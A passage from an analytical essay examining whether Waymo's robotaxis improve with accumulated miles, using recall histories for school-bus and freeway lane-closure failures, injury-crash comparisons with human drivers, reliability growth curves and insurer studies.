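All three figures are consistent with "thousands weekly". NHTSA could be right that most incidents came after the fix and Waymo could still be right that its cars improved, or the cars may have got slightly worse. Even in the last row, the rate after the fix is more than a third of the original, which would be a poor result for a correction aimed at a known fault.

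Miles are an imperfect substitute because the fleet's weekly mileage nearly doubled between autumn 2025 and the spring, but it may have added those miles at night or in districts with few schools. Adjusting for miles is still better than relying on raw counts. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the fleet's crash rate per million miles fell.

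The freeway incidents also came in clusters. All 13 in the June recall happened on three days, and several cars that enter the same closure on the same night count as one piece of evidence. The 24 freeway incidents of 2026 may therefore represent ten closures or fewer. With so few, one badly marked construction site or one quiet month can give a misleading picture of whether a fix worked.

### Weighing the explanations

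Growth in mileage is the explanation most favourable to Waymo, and it may account for much of the school bus count. It explains the freeway incidents less well. Waymo had 13 in about six months of public service before the June fix, or one every two weeks. It had at least 11 in the 20 weeks from its return to freeways on 25 June to 9 November, which is slightly more often. The number of cars covered by the recalls rose by only 16%. Waymo may have increased its freeway miles much faster than its fleet, but it would have to publish those miles to make the argument convincing.

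Better reporting could also raise the count, and for school buses it probably did. After the video from Atlanta, districts, journalists and regulators were looking for violations, and NHTSA made Waymo search its own records. The Austin figures are less open to this objection because cameras on the buses record violations whether or not anyone is looking for them. Waymo can check its logs for cars that drove through closed freeway lanes, so that count shouldn't depend on witnesses. But its autumn list starts on 1 October, and an outsider can't tell whether the previous three months had no incidents or Waymo only began counting then.

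The remaining explanation, that one name covers many situations, fits the evidence best. "Passing a stopped school bus" includes a car whose software judges that it is in the way and a car that receives a wrong answer from someone in Michigan. "Entering a closed lane" includes a missed sign on a ramp and a gap between cones. If two failures are of the same type only when one fix covers both, these are at least four types. The closest documented case from another company also fits this explanation. Tesla's updated visibility warning would have affected only three of the nine crashes NHTSA was examining. Tesla's system has a supervising driver, so the comparison applies only to how much of a problem one fix covers.

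This explanation does not excuse the failures, because a developer can always describe the latest one narrowly enough to make it seem new. Waymo's fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, yet Baron reports that its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the first school bus incident an "edge case". TNW points out that construction zones are ordinary too.

Koopman's two imaginary worlds both assume that the developer perfectly fixes every type of surprise it meets. Waymo's freeway record shows that this assumption can be too optimistic, even when the situation is common, the company is experienced and regulators are watching the fix. The fleet found the failures quickly, as supporters of road miles predict, but fixing them took longer. The school bus fix seems to have worked by the spring, after more than one attempt, while the fix for closed lanes had not worked by November.

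### What would settle it

The most useful test would be to replay Waymo's freeway incidents in simulation. Waymo has recordings from before and after the June fix, and it could run both sets on both versions of the software without any new driving.

| Result of the replay | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The new software still enters the closures from April and May | The fix failed |
| It handles those, but both versions enter the autumn closures | The autumn closures are a new type |
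| The old software handles the autumn closures and the new software doesn't | The fix caused a new failure |

Incidents could fall into different rows, and the number in each would show how much of the problem the fix covered. Someone outside the company should judge the results, using a rule set before the replay for what counts as the same type.

To calculate a failure rate for each software version, Waymo would have to publish its failures and the number of relevant encounters, such as how many school buses with flashing lights its cars met and how many separate lane closures they passed. It would have to count failures the same way for every version, using its own logs rather than citations. It should also list separately the encounters it avoided by keeping cars away, because a narrower operating domain can make a failure rarer without making the car better at handling the situation.

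If the old rate was one violation in 900 school bus encounters, showing a tenfold improvement with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 encounters without a violation, or only nine school weeks at 3,000 a week. Lane closures will take longer because several cars passing the same cones count as one encounter. The specialists now testing on freeways can start collecting lane-closure encounters, provided that they record what the car was about to do each time they take the wheel.

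## Whether crash rates fall as miles accumulate

Supporters of validation by road miles expect crash rates to fall as a fleet learns. Waymo has published the most data for checking this, in a comparison with human drivers that it updates every few months. But a crash rate counts every kind of crash, so it can fall even while a car keeps failing at closed lanes.

The table shows how many fewer crashes per mile Waymo's driverless cars had than human drivers. An any-injury crash is one in which anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car, reports being hurt. A serious-injury crash is one in which the police record a death or an incapacitating injury.

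| Driverless miles | Data through | Fewer any-injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% | Not published |
| 22 million | June 2024 | 73% | Not published |
| 56.7 million | January 2025 | About 80% | 85% |
| 127 million | September 2025 | 81% | 90% |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

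The figures for 7.1 and 56.7 million miles come from two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* covered the 22-million-mile edition of Waymo's safety page, and the later rows come from successive editions of that page. Shahan (2025), in *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, saw "solid looking safety improvement trends" in the 127-million-mile edition. But each edition compares Waymo with human drivers, not with its own earlier driving.

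The any-injury figure has stayed near 80%, while the serious-injury figure has risen from 85% to 95%. The rise depends on very few crashes, so it is weak evidence of learning.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles matches their rate, but would seem to crash twice as often if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

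Two adjustments raise the benchmark. Police reports miss roughly 32% of injury crashes in the US, so Waymo divides the any-injury rate by 0.68. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. According to Waymo (2025), the second adjustment raised the any-injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles in the data up to July 2024.

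Both adjustments are reasonable, and both increase Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers. Without them, the latest benchmark would fall from 3.77 to roughly 2.0, and the reduction in injury crashes would be about 66% instead of 82%. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are a useful check because Waymo doesn't correct them for underreporting, and it had 82% fewer of those too. The advantage is therefore large by all of these measures, though its size depends on the method.

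The method also changed between editions. In October 2024 Waymo introduced the weighting by district, which alone would have raised the 73% in the table to 79%. But the same edition began to include injuries of unknown severity and reclassified some other cases, which added six older crashes to a total of only about 17. The two changes nearly cancelled out. Waymo added serious injuries to the page in June 2025 and Atlanta in 2026. A rise or fall between the early rows of the table is therefore weak evidence of a change in the cars' safety.

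### What a cumulative figure hides

Every edition covers all the miles since the fleet's first, so recent driving is averaged with years of older data. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo had about 0.53 injury crashes per million miles. If the rate had been 1.0, nearly twice as high, the headline figure would have fallen only from 82% to 80%.

The serious-injury figure shows the opposite effect. Waymo publishes the percentage and the number of crashes avoided, and the crash counts can be calculated from these. At 127 million miles, its cars had been in 3 serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 30. At 271 million miles, its cars had still been in only 3, where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction rose from 90% to 95% because the fleet kept driving without another such crash.

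That is good news, but it may not be evidence of learning. If the rate had never changed, there would still be a 10% chance that all three crashes fell within the first 127 million miles. The count may also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three crashes are consistent with any true reduction between about 85% and 99%. The 85% reduction estimated at 56.7 million miles was even less certain, because it was based on about two crashes.

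### Crash rates for separate periods

Subtracting each edition's totals from the next edition's gives the crashes and miles for each quarter. The table shows the results for any-injury crashes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Human benchmark on the same miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.90) | 4.0 | 81% |
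| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.93) | 3.7 | 83% |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 (0.47 to 0.95) | 3.9 | 83% |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 (0.35 to 0.77) | 3.2 | 83% |

The third row includes all of Atlanta's earlier miles, which Waymo added to the total in that edition. In the other four cities, the rate after September 2025 was 18% lower than before. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 39% to a rise of 10%, so the data suggest an improvement but don't establish one.

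The last two columns weaken the case further. In the latest quarter, Waymo's crash rate dropped, but so did the rate expected of human drivers on the same miles, most likely because the cars spent more of their time on easier streets. Relative to human drivers, Waymo performed about the same in each of the last three quarters. These two columns are less reliable than the crash counts. In Phoenix, the benchmark for successive quarters jumps from 1.7 to 2.3 to 1.4, which suggests that Waymo also recalculated it for older miles.

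Airbag crashes barely changed, from 0.31 per million miles up to September 2025 to 0.28 afterwards. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles Waymo's filings with California, shows that collisions rose from 6.2 per 100,000 trips in the third quarter of 2025 to 7.1 in the fourth. The filings imply about 165 collisions in the third quarter and about 260 in the fourth, so chance could explain the difference in rates. Longer trips would also raise the rate per trip, even if the cars drove just as well.

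### What else changed

The injury crash rate depends heavily on where the fleet drives, as the city figures show. Each cell gives injury crashes per million miles, with the number of crashes in brackets.

| City | Up to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 (33) | 0.53 (19) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.88 (34) | 0.48 (21) |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (23) | 0.84 (35) |
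| Austin | 0.63 (4) | 0.48 (7) |

A growing share of the miles was driven in Los Angeles, where injury crashes are relatively common, and a shrinking share in Phoenix. If each city had kept its earlier crash rate, the fleet would have had about 106 injury crashes in the later period. It had 82, or 23% fewer. Allowing for the mix of cities makes the improvement look slightly bigger, but it is still not statistically significant.

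Most of the fall came from the Bay Area, where the type of driving seems to have changed. The human benchmark there was about 5.6 injury crashes per million miles for the newer miles, compared with 7.9 for the older ones. Waymo's crash rate fell from 11% of the benchmark to 9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the apparent progress could have come from Waymo expanding into quieter places.

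Waymo also combines data from all its software and hardware versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. It expects to study shorter periods as it drives more. Even then, the software and vehicles will have changed over the same time that the miles accumulated. A better sensor or a larger network could lower the crash rate even if the extra miles contributed nothing.

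There may also be a limit to how far better driving can reduce injury crashes. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's reduction was 48% for these, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but a car that brakes correctly can still be hit from behind. If that explains many of the 88, the any-injury rate could level off even if the software keeps improving.

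### Reliability growth models

Engineers who test new machines have long had a way to ask whether failures become rarer with use. They assume that the number of failures, *N*, grows as a power of the miles driven, *t*:

*N* = *a* × *t*^*b*

Here *a* sets the scale. Failures arrive at a constant rate if *b* is 1, become rarer if *b* is below 1, and become more frequent if *b* is above 1. The failure rate at a given moment is *a* × *b* × *t*^(*b*−1), which equals *b* times the average rate so far. The table compares two invented fleets that each have 10 failures in their first million miles.

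| Miles driven | Total failures, *b* = 1 | Total failures, *b* = 0.7 | Current rate per million miles, *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 10 million | 100 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 251 | 1.8 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1,259 | 0.9 |

With *b* at 0.7, the current crash rate falls by 19% each time the mileage doubles. Each further 19% drop takes twice as many miles as the last, so a fleet that has already driven a long way improves slowly even if the model holds.

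Fitting this curve to Waymo's four periods gives a *b* of about 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.07. The best estimate is that the injury crash rate falls by 9% with each doubling of miles, but the interval runs from a 19% fall to a 5% rise. Miles are the only explanatory variable in the model, so the estimate includes any change that came from new software or easier streets.

Most published work of this kind uses disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. California has required companies that test on its roads to report them every year. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2022) fitted several growth curves to four companies' reports. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied reliability growth models to Waymo's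 reports in their work on road testing. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) found that disengagements per mile tended to fall as companies drove further.

Disengagements are plentiful, which makes the curves easier to fit, but they measure safety poorly. Cautious test drivers take over sooner than relaxed ones. Companies also differ in which takeovers they consider reportable, and they can improve their figures by testing on easier roads. Waymo reported one disengagement per roughly 30,000 miles in 2020 and one per roughly 8,000 in 2021. It was testing much more in San Francisco, where the streets are harder, and its cars almost certainly hadn't become four times worse in a year. Once a company removes the test drivers from its best cars, no one is there to take over, so paid driverless trips don't appear in the figures at all.

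### Evidence from insurers

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) want more independent evaluations because so much of the data comes from Waymo itself. Insurance claims provide some of that independence, since they come from people seeking compensation and don't depend on how a company classifies its crashes.

Researchers led by the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. In the second, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of recent car models, a stricter comparison group, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

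Waymo worked with Swiss Re on this research and Waymo employees co-wrote it, so the studies aren't independent. The injury result also rests on only 2 claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. That count is consistent with a true reduction anywhere between about 72% and 99%. The reduction in property damage claims rose from 76% to 88%, but this is also weak evidence that the system improved, because the first study had only about three such claims.

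The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, ran a more independent check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies have to report scrapes that a private driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read 736 reports and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

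The researchers still had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, and their lead author, Eric Teoh, had co-written the checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. But they decided for themselves which crashes to count, and their injury result is almost identical to Waymo's. It also covers the fleet's early years. If Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes over its first 50 million miles and has had about 83% fewer in recent quarters, it had most of its advantage from early on.

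The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both figures could be right if the cars mainly prevent more severe crashes. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards busy districts, which probably widens the gap. In Austin, IIHS found that the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was small.

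### Other operators

No comparable rate exists for Waymo's competitors. IIHS attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, 10 to Zoox and 10 to other companies, but none of them publishes its driverless mileage. Zoox's 10 crashes could be a poor record or a good one, depending on whether its cars drove 2 million miles or 20 million. The regulator requires companies to report their crashes but not their driverless mileage. IIHS concludes that the current system can't monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, and a simple rule requiring mileage reports would remove the biggest obstacle.

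Tesla publishes mileage for Full Self-Driving, and a headline on Basenor's blog calls the system twice as safe as manual driving. That claim compares people driving alone with people supervising the software, so it can't show how often the software would crash by itself. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it more on easy roads, the crash rate will be low whatever the software contributes, and Tesla can't directly sort its fleet-wide data to correct for this. A falling crash rate over time would also be hard to attribute to the software alone, because customers may get better at supervising it as it improves.

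### Why a low average is compatible with repeated failures

Waymo argues that its crash rates wouldn't be so much lower if its cars couldn't handle many of the difficult situations people face. This argument holds for common difficulties, such as another driver running a red light, but not for rare ones.

A car can fail every time in a rare situation without noticeably changing its average crash rate. Suppose a situation occurs once per million miles, the car always gets it wrong, and one error in 100 injures somebody. Over 271 million miles, the car would fail 271 times and cause about 3 injury crashes. The total would rise from 183 to 186, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. Some failures don't affect the crash figures at all. Waymo reported no collisions in its school bus recall, for example, so those violations added nothing to its crash rate. Its freeway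 incidents couldn't affect the published comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets.

But such failures don't cancel the average either, because Waymo's count already includes any injuries they cause. They would have had to cause 841 more injury crashes than the fleet had to erase its advantage, so one robotaxi in a closed lane doesn't prove that people drive more safely.

The average still doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. An error that has hurt nobody in 20 cases could kill a child in the next, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to measure deaths separately. The people at risk may also not be the ones who benefit, since a lower crash rate across a city does little for a road crew whose closed lane the cars keep entering. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to show that the cars are safe enough, and leaves that judgement to its safety case.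 The average is also a weak guide to risk in places where an otherwise rare situation is common, such as northern cities with frequent snow.

### Isolating the effect of exposure

To find out what the miles themselves contribute, a developer would have to vary them and keep everything else the same. It could train separate copies of one network design on the fleet's first 50, 100 and 200 million driverless miles, with the same computing power, sensors and labelling rules. All the copies would then drive the same simulated conflicts, based on recordings from later months that none of them had trained on. If the copies trained on more miles caused fewer crashes, the extra miles would be the reason. Testers should score rare situations separately.

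A road test would have to confirm the result. The developer could take two of the copies that had passed its safety checks and assign them at random to cars in the same cities during the same weeks. Weather, passengers and traffic would then affect both groups equally. The developer would no longer need the human benchmark, because it would compare the two groups with each other.

Injury crashes are too rare for this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference, each version would need more than 500 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take about five years to drive that far with both versions. Near misses might be 100 times as common, in which case about 5 million miles per version would be enough, and the fleet could finish both in less than three weeks. The developer would have to define a near miss before the test and show from older data that cars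 with fewer near misses also have fewer injury crashes. It would also have to publish the result even if the extra miles made no difference.
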